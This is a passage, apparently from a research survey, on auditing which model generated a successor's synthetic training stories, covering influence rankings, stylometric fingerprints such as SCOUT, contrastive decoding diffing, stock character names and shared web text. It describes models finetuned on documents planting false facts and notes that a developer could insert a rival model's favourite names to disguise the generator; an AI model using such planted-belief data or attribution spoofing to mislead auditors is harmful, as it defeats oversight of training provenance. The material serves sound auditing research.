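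They suspect that a few important tokens are scattered over many lists, so averaging over a list loses much of the signal. If stories carry hidden traits in the same way, no small set of stories will account for a trait. Scoring individual words might work better. Deleting a tenth of a story's words would leave it barely readable, but the developer could keep those words in place and exclude them from the loss, as Weckbecker and colleagues did with tokens.

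### Checking a ranking by retraining

Researchers can test a ranking by removing the top-ranked documents, retraining the model, and comparing the result with removing a random group of the same size. Quirke and colleagues did this for a model's knowledge of biosecurity. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest MAGIC scores raised the model's loss on a test of that knowledge by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

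Bouadi and colleagues added a third group, the lowest-ranked items. Their models had trained on 5,000 artificial prediction tasks, and the researchers measured accuracy on real tasks with a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. All the retrained models trained for the same number of steps, regardless of dataset size.

| Tasks removed (5% of the total) | Fall in score |
|---|---|
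| Highest influence | 0.013 |
| Random, average of four groups | 0.002 |
| Lowest influence | −0.003 |

The random results had a standard deviation of 0.004, so the effect of removing the top group stands out, but not by much. Removing 10% of the tasks lowered the result by 0.012 when they were the top group and by 0.004 when they were a random group.

They also tested whether a method that finds the right kind of task also finds the tasks whose removal has the largest effect. Some tasks contained a misleading shortcut, and TracIn ranked more of these near the top than influence functions did, at 1.81 times their normal share compared with 1.60. But within the shortcut tasks, removing those that influence functions ranked highest had a larger effect relative to random removal, 0.030 compared with 0.023. By analogy, a method could rank many of A's stories near the top and still miss the ones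 that changed the successor.

To test a claim about A as a writer, the developer should replace A's top-ranked stories with B's versions of the same outlines, because removing the stories would remove their outlines too. A second run should replace a random group of A's stories in the same way. If the paired scores are right, the first replacement should move A's successor further towards B's successor than the second does.

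The difference may be hard to detect. In the invented example, replacing all of A's stories with B's lowered deference by 6 points. Replacing a random 5% might lower it by 0.3 points, and replacing the top 5% might lower it by 1.5 points if those stories had five times the average effect. If the standard deviation between training runs were 3 points, each group would need about 50 runs for the 1.2-point difference to be twice its standard error. Replacing more stories could make the effect larger, and measuring log-probabilities instead of test scores might reduce the noise.

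## Recognising the generator by its style and stock characters

An outside auditor who has only the finished model and its answers can't trace a trait to particular training stories or retrain the model on stories from another generator. The answers can still contain clues to the generator, because a model trained on another model's text picks up some of that model's sentence patterns, formatting and frequently used character names. Measurable habits like these make up a stylometric fingerprint.

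### Choosing among five teachers

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which of five teacher models had written a student model's training text. The teachers were Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Gemma 2 9B and two sizes of Llama 3. Each wrote summaries, reasoned answers to questions and replies to instructions. The researchers then trained copies of GPT-2 as students, each on text from a single teacher.

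Comparing the student's text with each teacher's did not reliably identify the real teacher. On one set of questions, a student of the smaller Llama model had a word-overlap score of 0.54 with its real teacher and 0.56 with both the larger Llama model and Mixtral. A classifier that used only such similarity scores did little better than a coin toss.

The researchers also tried perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. Gemma's perplexity was much higher on summaries written by its own student. One might expect a teacher to predict its student's writing well, since models usually predict their own writing well.

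Grammar worked better. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "Let me start" becomes verb, pronoun, verb. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher from the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech in the teachers' text, and ran it on the students' text, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Task | Part-of-speech templates | Sequences of one to four words | BERT, a small language model |
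|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 60% | 58% | 46% |
| Medical summaries (PubMed) | 71% | 68% | 55% |
| Film review summaries | 54% | 44% | 40% |
| CommonsenseQA questions | 69% | 56% | 44% |
| OpenbookQA questions | 51% | 48% | 38% |
| QuaRel questions | 59% | 50% | 35% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 55% | 56% | 51% |

The templates did best on six of the seven tasks, although ordinary word sequences often did nearly as well. Word choice depends heavily on the subject, but the same grammatical habit can appear in both a film review and a medical summary.

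These accuracies are for single texts, and whether they are high enough depends on how the errors are distributed. If the classifier is right about 60% of every student's texts and its errors are scattered, a majority vote over a few hundred texts will almost always identify the teacher. If it always recognises three of the teachers and never the other two, the average is also 60%, but more texts won't help identify those two. The classifier also has to name one of the five teachers, even if the student learned from a sixth model.

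### SCOUT, step by step

Jang and colleagues designed their method, SCOUT, for a harder case, in which the student has had further training since it learned from the teacher and the real teacher may not be among the candidates. The idea of correcting for how close the candidates are to each other, applied earlier to value profiles, comes from this method. The full procedure has six steps:

1. The auditor gives the same prompts, usually 200, to the student and to every candidate teacher, and collects the answers. SCOUT needs nothing else from any of the models.
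2. A program tags each word and symbol with its part of speech and counts every run of three, four or five tags. A candidate's average counts over all the prompts form its profile. The student's answers stay separate.
3. The program drops patterns that all the candidates use about equally. For each pattern, it divides the standard deviation of the candidates' rates by their average rate, then removes the 15% of patterns with the lowest results.
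4. For each prompt i, it measures the distance between the student S and each candidate T as d_i(S, T) = 1 − cos(S's counts, T's profile). The distance is 0 if the patterns occur in the same proportions and 1 if the two have no pattern in common.
5. It repeats the measurement with each of the other candidates in the student's place. This gives μ_i(T), their average distance from T on that prompt, and σ(T), the standard deviation of their distances over all the prompts. The student's score is

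   Z(S, T) = average over prompts of [d_i(S, T) − μ_i(T)] / σ(T)

6. The candidate with the lowest score is the best guess. SCOUT names it only if the runner-up's score is higher by at least a set threshold, and otherwise abstains.

To illustrate the third step, suppose an article followed by an adjective and a noun makes up 1.9%, 2.0% and 2.1% of three candidates' patterns. The standard deviation divided by the average is 0.04, so this pattern hardly helps to tell them apart. If "let me" followed by a verb makes up 0.1%, 0.1% and 1.0%, the ratio is 1.06, so that pattern is worth keeping.

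The fifth step uses a separate average for each prompt because prompts also affect grammar. If a user asks for a recipe, every model will write a list of ingredients, so the student's list should not count as a resemblance to any one candidate.

Many of the patterns are easy to recognise once translated back into words. On maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B starts its steps with headings such as "Step 1", while Qwen3 8B repeatedly writes "let me". GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, leaves out subjects and articles, as in "Thus answer". Llama 3 70B wrote "I hope it is correct" in 140 of 200 answers.

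### What survives later training

Jang and colleagues first tested SCOUT on small students of three known teachers. The candidates were those three teachers and a fourth model that had taught none of the students. To succeed, SCOUT had to name the right teacher on two separate sets of prompts. It did so for 18 of 19 students trained on maths and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the list, SCOUT never accepted any of the others.

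The threshold is harder to set for an unfamiliar teacher. When the researchers chose it without using any of that teacher's students, SCOUT's correct decisions to accept or abstain fell from 74 of 76 to 58 on the maths students, with no such fall for conversation.

Of the 12 public descendants of DeepSeek-R1's students mentioned earlier, ten had since gone through reinforcement learning or self-play without any more of R1's text, and the other two had been trained on more of it. SCOUT picked R1 for all 12, on both maths and conversation prompts. The part-of-speech classifier from *Who Taught You That?* picked R1 for nine of the 12 on maths prompts and one on conversation prompts.

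The 12 successes were not independent, since all the models had the same original teacher and came from one of two parents. SCOUT also had to choose a candidate in this test, so the result doesn't show how well it would abstain with models that have had later training.

The researchers also followed 13 other public models from one saved version to the next, with five different teachers between them. On maths prompts, each model's style moved towards its teacher's when it trained on the teacher's text. It was still closer than at the start after every later stage, including preference training and reinforcement learning. Later training strengthened the resemblance in some descendants of R1 and weakened it in others.

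A model can also resemble two teachers. Dream 7B trained on replies from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its style moved towards both, and four later versions were still closer to each than the original had been. If several models wrote a story corpus, an auditor who expects only one could miss the others.

Further training on another model's text is more of a threat. Jang and colleagues found that it can make an earlier teacher impossible to recover with any method they tried. Adding close relatives of the teacher to the candidate list also made SCOUT much worse at picking the exact model, so an auditor might be able to name the teacher's model family but not the version.

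The choice of prompts probably matters a great deal for a successor trained on stories. The students in these experiments were trained and tested on answers. A story-trained successor has usually also trained on chats, which a different model may have written, so its chat replies may mostly reflect that model's style. It would be better to ask the successor for stories and compare them with the candidates' stories.

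### What a paraphrase leaves behind

If a developer had one model reword another's stories, it would be useful to know how much of the first model's style remained. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) measured how recognisable each model's style was in its own text. Eight models from different companies and families answered about 800 prompts, and a classifier was trained to identify which model had written each answer from its layout, grammar, vocabulary and a numerical summary of its meaning. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

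| Version of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% |
| A third of suitable sentences paraphrased | 77.9% |
| Fully paraphrased | 71.9% |
| Fully paraphrased, with opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation removed | 55.9% |

Altering the text reduced accuracy less here than in the passages on financial risk described earlier, where paraphrasing cut it almost in half. Much of the accuracy seems to come from word choice. On the original text, a classifier that used only words and strings of characters scored 80.1%, nearly as high as one that used all the features. Accuracy was much lower on short excerpts, at only 22% to 27% for 50 words of the most heavily altered text.

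The type of writing affected the classifier's accuracy even more than paraphrasing did. When Modarres and colleagues tested it on five kinds of task, using prompts it hadn't been trained on, it correctly classified 88% of creative writing, but only 36% of rewritten text and 39% of text that combined supplied sources. Fiction gives a writer a lot of freedom, so stories are a good place to look for a generator's style. A model that only rewords someone else's story will probably leave less of its own style in the text.

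A student can write in a recognisably different way from its teacher, even when it is closer to that teacher than to any other candidate. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish three students from their teachers. The classifiers were right 75% of the time for a Llama pair, 78% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Telling apart models trained on the same text

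Models can differ in style for reasons other than who wrote their training text. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three models of the same size on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. A classifier then identified which of the three had written a text 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the models differed in learning rate instead, it was right 49.4% of the time, and when they differed in size, 55.6%.

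Finetuning had a similar effect. When three copies of one model were finetuned on the same instructions in different orders, the classifier identified the right copy 40.3% of the time. Models with different training data differ much more. For six public models from different developers, the classifier was right 85% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The differences between models trained on the same data also shrank as Suzuki and colleagues extended training to a trillion tokens.

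A classifier's ability to distinguish A's successor from B's doesn't by itself show that the choice of generator affected their style. The developer should also train two successors on A's stories with different seeds and measure how well a classifier tells them apart. If, to use invented numbers, it is right 60% of the time for those two and 75% of the time for one successor of A and one of B, only the increase from 60% to 75% is evidence that the choice of generator made a difference.

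### Amplifying what finetuning added

SCOUT compares a student with a list of candidates. Contrastive decoding diffing needs no such list and brings out the content of the training documents, including details that the writer added without being asked. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, compare a model before and after finetuning and exaggerate the difference as it writes. At each step, every possible next word w gets the score

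score(w) = (1 + β) log p_after(w) − β log p_before(w)

where p_after and p_before are the probabilities that the finetuned and original models give to that word. (Strictly, the models choose tokens, which may be parts of words.) The setting β controls the amount of exaggeration. At 0, the text is ordinary output from the finetuned model. At 1, the usual setting, a word's new probability is proportional to p_after² / p_before.

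Suppose the text so far is "Dr. Elena" and the finetuned model gives "Rodriguez" and "Rossi" a probability of 0.3 each. The original model gives "Rodriguez" 0.02 and "Rossi" 0.3. The formula gives 0.09/0.02 = 4.5 for "Rodriguez" and 0.09/0.3 = 0.3 for "Rossi". "Rodriguez" becomes 15 times as likely as "Rossi" because finetuning raised its probability but not that of "Rossi".

Dividing by a tiny probability could also give nonsense words high scores, so the method uses only words whose probability in the finetuned model is at least a tenth of the most likely word's.

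The researchers leave out the chat markers and start the text with either nothing or a single word ("The", "In", "A" or "It"). These openings suggest no topic, so finetuning has more influence on what the model writes next. The researchers generate ten texts from each opening, and another model summarises all 50.

They tested this on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model had trained on synthetic documents that presented one set of false facts as true, for example that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, or that an expert committee voted 12–0 for a new drug. In 16 of 20 cases, the summary recovered several specific details, such as names or numbers. The Activation Difference Lens, a method that requires full access to the network's internals, usually recovered only the general topic.

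Contrastive decoding diffing needs the probabilities of both models, so it suits a developer or someone studying open models, but not an outsider who can only chat with a commercial successor. Each model in these tests was also finetuned on a single topic. A story corpus mixed into a much larger training run might leave a fainter signal.

### Dr. Elena Rodriguez

Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was not among the false facts, also appeared in the outputs as a baking scientist, the chair of a drug committee, a chief technology officer, a political researcher and an expert on ancient building materials. Claude Sonnet had written the training documents and had apparently used her repeatedly as its default expert. The figure of 47% also appeared in outputs on three unrelated topics: drug approval, software and Roman concrete.

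Brzozowski and colleagues counted how many training documents named her and how many of the 200 outputs on each topic did.

| Topic of the false facts | Training documents naming her | Outputs naming her | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug's approval | 56.0% | 48.0% | 0.86 |
| Comments in computer code | 52.9% | 35.5% | 0.67 |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% | 0.31 |
| A vote on abortion in Kansas | 24.6% | 25.0% | 1.02 |
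| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% | 98 |

For the first four topics, this is good evidence that a writer's unrequested habit can pass into another model. The ratio for Roman concrete may be low because another invented scientist, Marina Castelletti, took Rodriguez's place. Those documents were meant to feature her, and she appeared in 98.9% of them. The ratios depend on β and on the openings, so they are not rates of inheritance, and the finetuned models might mention Rodriguez much less often in ordinary chats.

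The cake documents don't fit the pattern at all. Brzozowski and colleagues suspect this is because of how the documents were made. One model wrote them and another, Claude 3.5 Haiku, revised them. A different version of Claude may have written the originals for cakes, and Rodriguez may have entered mainly during revision, in which case a search of the originals would have missed her. The researchers could not confirm this from the surviving records, which don't show which version wrote the originals for each topic.

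If they are right, the 0.5% was counted from the wrong text. It is less likely that the formula exaggerated her frequency, because it didn't put her much above her share of the documents for any other topic. A third possibility is that the models already associated her with this kind of document from earlier training text. Finetuning on Claude's professional-sounding prose about cakes might then have led them to mention her, even if few of the documents named her.

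One could test this by replacing Rodriguez's name with an unusual one throughout the final cake documents and finetuning again. If Rodriguez still appeared in the outputs, the name must have come from a source other than those documents. Some of its appearances in the other four topics might then come from that source too.

### Names that point to a family and a version

A recovered name identifies a generator only if other generators rarely use it. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models to invent scientists and other experts. Each family had its own favourites:

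- Claude Sonnet 4 named Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds of its answers when asked for one expert. When asked for two, it paired her with Marcus Chen 23% of the time.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash named Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers, and paired him with Lena Petrova in 37% of the answers about two experts.
- GPT models favoured Elara Voss, who appeared in at most 23% of answers and had no regular partner.

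A pair of character names is better evidence than a single name, because two models might both often use the name Elena but are less likely to both pair Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen.

The names also changed between versions. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, used both Elena Rodriguez and Elena Vasquez, but Rodriguez was gone from versions released from September 2025 onwards. Vasquez later fell to 6% in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Brzozowski and Chung think Anthropic actively suppressed the names, although a change in training data could have had the same effect. In either case, a successor that keeps writing about Dr. Rodriguez probably learned from documents by an older Claude model.

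The dating is rough because each result rests on only 30 prompts. Opus 4 named Rodriguez in five of its 30 answers, which is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 34%. A version that named her in none of its 30 answers might still use her occasionally, and it would have many chances to do so in a corpus of 12,000 stories.

### Lighthouses everywhere

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, seem to have found the opposite. They collected 20,000 stories from four models using simple requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and they report little difference between the models. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51% of the stories and "keeper" in 48%. The other nine words were three names (Elias, Mara and Elara) and six occupations, including baker and clockmaker.

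If every model writes about lighthouse keepers, a successor that does so could have learned the habit from any of them. But the detailed counts differ much more between models for names than for settings. The table gives uses per million words.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
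| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| Keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 |
| Lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

The two papers therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. Hamilton and Mimno looked for shared vocabulary and kept only words that at least two of the four models had used. Brzozowski and Chung looked for names that distinguish one model family from another. Both sets of results are consistent with recent models sharing a stock of settings and occupations but using different characters.

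A lighthouse in a successor's stories is weak evidence of which model wrote its training stories. It suggests that the successor learned from some recent language model, because "lighthouse" is hundreds of times more common in such models' stories than in published novels. But it barely separates the candidates, since Claude, which used the word most, used it only 2.3 times as often as Gemini. The name "Elias" is more useful, because Gemini used it about 12 times as often as GPT or OLMo and over 1,000 times as often as Claude. It points to Gemini, but only if the list of candidates includes every likely generator and the right version of each.

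The name Elara shows how unreliable such a conclusion can be. *The Ghost Couple* associates the name with GPT, but here GPT-5.4 Mini rarely used it, while OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used it constantly. Differences in versions and prompts may be enough to explain this. OLMo's later training also included many conversations with ChatGPT, so it may have picked up the name from an older GPT model. An auditor who found a successor writing about Elara might then have to work out whether its training stories came from OLMo or from the model that OLMo learned from.

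A successor's frequent use of a name doesn't show how much of the generator's text it was trained on. Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo's post-training data and found 78,958 stories, of which only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The words were more common in the data for preference training and reinforcement learning than in the example conversations, so those stages may have amplified them. Lighthouses could dominate a successor's fiction even if only a small part of its training stories mentioned one.

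Stock names have also spread beyond the models that first produced them. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records in Zenodo, a research repository, attributed to two journals that don't exist. Elena Vasquez was the most common author, with 77 papers. A new model could learn her name from such pages even if its developer never used Claude. A control successor trained without the stories would show how often the name appears anyway.

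A generator may still have written stories that lack its favourite names, because a developer can ban those names, as Anthropic does, or replace them all with a simple program. The same program could insert Aris Thorne to make it look as if Gemini had written the stories. Grammar is harder to disguise, so an auditor should give it more weight when names and grammar point to different models.

### Why style can pass on without values

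A strong match in style is good evidence that the successor trained on the generator's text, either directly or through text the generator had influenced. It doesn't show that the successor took on the generator's values. Part-of-speech patterns can't reveal values, because "Let me help" and "Let me refuse" have the same grammar.

A generator's style probably also passes on more easily than its other traits. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, for example, students copied the length of their teachers' reasoning but not the teachers' differences in skill. Every sentence in a story is an example of the generator's style, but its attitude to human authority may matter in only one scene. The developer's instructions usually specify what the characters should value and leave the prose to the generator, so two generators that follow them closely will produce stories with the same values in different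 styles.

A teacher model might also pass on values that its style doesn't reveal. Tang and Yen's harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers were copies of one Qwen model and probably had nearly the same style, but their students avoided harm at very different rates. A test like SCOUT might correctly trace both groups of students to Qwen without showing which copy taught them.

A developer who runs a generator swap could test whether style and values shift together. For each generator, the developer would measure how far the successor's style had moved towards the generator's, compared with a control successor, and how far its values had moved. If style predicted values, the generators with the largest effect on style would also have the largest effect on values. But with only five generators, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

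A design that separates plot from wording would need fewer generators. Two copies of one model, one trained to be deferential and the other defiant, would write stories from the same outlines. Two unrelated models, X and Y, which also differ in deference, would then each reword both sets. The results might look like this, with invented scores for deference:

| Writer of the original stories | Reworded by | Successor's style is closest to | Successor's deference |
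|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential copy | X | X | 62 |
| Deferential copy | Y | Y | 61 |
| Defiant copy | X | X | 56 |
| Defiant copy | Y | Y | 55 |

Here the successor's style follows the model that reworded the stories, while its deference depends almost entirely on the model that wrote them. An auditor who looked only at style would identify the model that reworded the stories and learn almost nothing about where the deference came from. If the deference scores had been 62 with X's wording and 56 with Y's, regardless of which model wrote the originals, both style and deference would have come from the wording.

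The developer would first have to check that the rewording had changed the style, since rewritten text carries a weak fingerprint. They could use SCOUT to compare the reworded stories with other fiction by X and Y. Each row of the table would also need several training runs.

The developer could get further evidence without more training by saving versions of the successor during a single run, for example after every thousand stories, and testing each one for style and deference. If the successor's style stopped changing after 2,000 stories while its deference was still rising after 10,000, a strong match in style in a small trial would be weak evidence of the values that the full corpus would eventually pass on.

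## Separating the stories from shared human text and later training

Even if the stories had no effect, any of several other influences could make a successor match its generator in both style and values. The two models were trained on much of the same human writing, and the successor's training data may also include the generator's older output from the web. The developer may have given both models the same written constitution, and may later have trained the successor on the generator's chat answers.

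### How alike unrelated models are

Unrelated assistants can agree closely on values. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote possible actions expressing ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, from a psychological theory. The researchers arranged these actions into 15,000 four-option questions, gave them to five American and five Chinese models, and profiled each model by how often it chose each value. Every pair of profiles correlated at 0.99 or 1.00, so on this test even a correlation of 0.99 between a successor and its generator would not be evidence of inheritance.

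The test itself may explain some of this agreement. When 47 people took a shorter version, correlations between pairs of them ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. But chance accounts for part of that spread, because each person answered only about 110 questions, while most of the models answered all 15,000 five times. The average human profile correlated at 0.99 with the average model profile. Some values may make for better advice in these situations, or the two models that wrote the actions may have made some values sound more appealing. Either would leave little room for a generator's profile to differ from those of other models.

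A standard values questionnaire separated the models a little better. Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.70 with the others on average, while all other pairs correlated above 0.85. But the questionnaire predicted the models' choices poorly, with an average correlation of 0.32 between the values a model stated and those it chose.

Studies with other tests mostly agree. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) found that in everyday dilemmas, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured exploration and growth most, and benevolence and connection least. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) compared 23 models and found strong correlations within families and sometimes between them. However, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that value orientations vary between models.

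A small successor could also move towards its generator merely by becoming more like large assistants in general. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), models of different origins clustered tightly at the edge of the range of human values, but smaller open models were more scattered. Minder and colleagues' models may have changed in this general way, since they came to resemble six flagship models that had written none of their training text. A developer looking for inheritance should choose traits on which unrelated models differ, and also report how closely the successor resembles those unrelated models.

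### The generator's older output

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that in August 2026, 24% of pages in Common Crawl contained text that AI had generated or edited, up from almost none before 2022. Common Crawl is a public web archive that supplies much of the training text for language models. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million of its pages and corrected for the detectors' errors. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

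They didn't identify which models wrote the text. Developers also filter web pages before training on them, so the share of machine text in a training corpus could be quite different. The share also varies a lot between sites. It was 11.6% for the most widely linked domains, such as Wikimedia, and 27.5% for the least linked, which include small businesses and personal sites. Choosing widely linked sites would reduce the amount of machine text but not remove it.

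A developer may also unintentionally train the successor on the generator's answers by using an open preference dataset. These chat datasets record which of two answers a person or model preferred, and they often contain answers from well-known assistants.

Older generator output on the web can make a comparison with a no-story control misleading. If the base model has already picked up generator A's manner from the web, training on A's stories will change it little, and the successor will hardly differ from the control. Training on generator B's stories might change it much more. A developer who compared each successor only with the control would conclude that A had little influence, even though A had already influenced the base model through the web. Older output doesn't bias a generator swap in an obvious way, because both successors start from the same base model, trained on the same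 web pages.

One solution is to pretrain a base model on text older than the generator. The developer should use a web archive from 2021 or earlier rather than select pages by their printed dates, since a page dated 2019 may have been rewritten recently. The chat data used in later training would also need to come from people or from an unrelated model. This would remove the generator's older output but leave the human text that both models share. The base model would also know nothing of ChatGPT or later assistants, so stories about AI might affect it differently than they would affect a current model.

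Alternatively, researchers can use a model with public training data and search that data for the generator's habits. Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo's post-training data for stock story words. A search works well for a name or phrase, but it can't easily find every passage that expresses deference, because the wording varies.

Minder and colleagues' public data could help with such a search. About 10% of the reflections mention one of five invented facts about the persona, such as its name or university. The researchers planned to test whether models learned these facts, but dropped the plan. The later chat answers repeat three of them, including that the assistant is called Cato. If any of the five appears only in the reflections, asking the finished models about it would show whether information from that stage alone had reached the assistant.

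### Subtracting what most models share

When retraining is impossible, a partial correlation can remove some of the common likeness. It measures how closely two profiles match after subtracting what a third profile predicts about each. Let S be the successor's profile, G the generator's, and M the average profile of several unrelated models. Then

partial correlation = (r_SG − r_SM × r_GM) / √[(1 − r_SM²)(1 − r_GM²)]

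where r_SG is the ordinary correlation between S and G, and so on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the successor correlates at 0.80 with the generator and 0.75 with the average of unrelated models, and the generator correlates at 0.85 with that average. The top of the formula is 0.80 − 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.1625. The bottom is √(0.4375 × 0.2775), or about 0.348. The partial correlation is 0.47.

So a good part of the likeness is common to most models, but a moderate amount remains. With only 16 values in each profile, the 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.79, so the remaining likeness could be due to chance.

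Even a precise estimate of 0.47 would not prove that the stories caused the likeness, because the average of a few models is an imperfect measure of what all models share. Correcting for noise lowers the apparent inheritance from 0.47 to 0.34 if 10% of the variation in that average is noise, and to 0.02 if 20% is.

The average also can't account for what only the successor and generator share. If one company built both, it may have trained them on the same private conversations or the same constitution, neither of which was used to train any outside model. The successor may also have been trained on the generator's chat answers, in which case the generator influenced it, but not through the stories.

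The correction can also remove too much. If the supposedly unrelated models also trained on the generator's output, they will share some of its peculiarities, and subtracting their average will remove part of what the generator passed on.

### Comparing the change with the generator's peculiarities

A developer who can train a control successor can ask the better question of whether the stories moved the successor in the same directions that the generator differs from other models. The invented scores below run from 0 to 100. The last column is the successor's score minus the control successor's.

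| Trait | Generator | Average of other models | Generator's difference from them | Change caused by the stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference (ordered) | 80 | 72 | +8 | +17 |
| Formality | 75 | 60 | +15 | +5 |
| Humour | 30 | 45 | −15 | −4 |
| Curiosity | 66 | 65 | +1 | 0 |

The generator is more formal and less humorous than most models, and the stories made the successor more formal and less humorous too, by about a third of the generator's difference from other models. Deference rose by more than that full difference because the developer asked for it, so it should not count as evidence of the generator's influence. If the developer measured dozens of traits that nobody had asked for, it could correlate the last two columns.

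Shared human text can't easily explain such a pattern, since the control successor was trained on it too. Later chat answers can't easily explain it either, provided both successors were trained on them and affected in the same way. But fiction by any writer might make a model more formal. To rule that out, the developer can train another successor on B's stories, measure how the two story-trained successors differ on each trait, and correlate those differences with the differences between their generators.

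### Family trees of models

Outsiders can't usually train a control, but they can compare large numbers of public models. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method that geneticists use to reconstruct family trees. They treat the opening of a text as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. Two models are similar if they often continue the same openings in the same way:

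similarity = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to a continuation, and the sums cover every opening and continuation. Identical models have a similarity of 1. If there is one opening with two continuations, and one model gives them probabilities of 75% and 25% while the other gives them 25% and 75%, the similarity is 0.375/0.625, or 0.6.

The method takes about 4,100 short queries per model. It correctly reconstructed the descent of five models from the Mistral family, but it also grouped OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, none of which descends from another. Yax and colleagues attribute the grouping to the models' training on versions of Common Crawl. Shared training text can therefore look like shared ancestry on such a tree.

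Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compare the meaning of whole answers instead of the first few letters. Each model answers 600 prompts, and another model turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers join these lists and compress them into a short signature for each model. They tested the method on 83 pairs of models with a documented relationship, such as a model and its finetuned version, and 83 random pairs. The best version ranked a related pair above a random one 99.2% of the time, compared with 78.8% for PhyloLM.

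These relationships mostly involve models that share weights. A successor trained on a generator's stories may have started from different weights, and its signature may then resemble the base model's. For example, Qwen models that had trained on DeepSeek's output still appeared near other Qwen models. A tree also gives each model one line of descent, but a successor may have learned from a base model, a story writer and the writer of its chat answers.

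Distance on the tree is also a poor measure of how much a model has learned. When Wu and colleagues finetuned a Llama model on maths problems, its signature moved by 0.69 after 10 examples and by 0.80, only about 16% further, after 10,000.

Family trees are more useful for correcting statistics. Suppose someone collects 12 public models with known teachers and finds that those with cautious teachers are more cautious. If most of the 12 descend from one model, they aren't 12 independent pieces of evidence. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. According to *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022), Francis Galton noted in 1889 that societies can't count as independent cases if they share a history or have borrowed from each other. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that linguists have the same problem with related and neighbouring languages.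 Borrowing also happens between language models. As *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out, developers train new models on text by older ones, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because they can't filter it out.

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much evidence remains. If k models have an average correlation of φ with each other, they are worth about

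k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6. The figure applies to mistakes on a reasoning task and might be quite different for values. If the 12 models in the example correlated at 0.5, they would be worth fewer than two.

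Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing one model from each family, or by testing a prediction on families they left out when fitting it, as Yax and colleagues did with benchmark scores. Biologists go further and use the tree to estimate how similar relatives should be from descent alone. Comparing sibling models also helps, because whatever they share can't explain a difference between them. In a generator swap, researchers make two sibling successors specifically for this comparison.

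### The same constitution

The constitution may explain much of the resemblance between Minder and colleagues' models and the flagships. The researchers checked whether their models ranked pairs of values in the order the constitution implies. Models trained on reflections from the start matched that order on 75% or 65% of the pairs, and the others on 28% to 32%, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Because there were only 16 values, no single model differed significantly from guessing, so even the constitution's influence on the ranking is uncertain.

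A developer could test this explanation by changing the constitution and keeping the same generator. If one version ranked privacy above creativity and another ranked them the other way, and each version's successor followed its ranking, the successors would have learned that ranking from the constitution. Traits that stayed the same under both versions but changed when the developer switched generators would be better candidates for an imprint.

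### Removing one article from the later training

The chat answers are harder to separate out, because the model trains on them after the synthetic text and they can teach the same things. Minder and colleagues found a way to separate the two. Their constitution has 35 numbered articles, which both the reflections and the chat answers cite by number. Article 3.4, for instance, forbids manipulation. For each of five articles, they removed every chat example that cited it, trained the model on the remaining examples, and asked questions that would normally call for that article.

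The model trained on reflections throughout pretraining still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, on average. It cited four of the five articles when they were missing, and the fifth had rarely appeared in the reflections. The control model, trained on the same chats but no reflections, never cited any of the five, so the citations must have come from the reflections.

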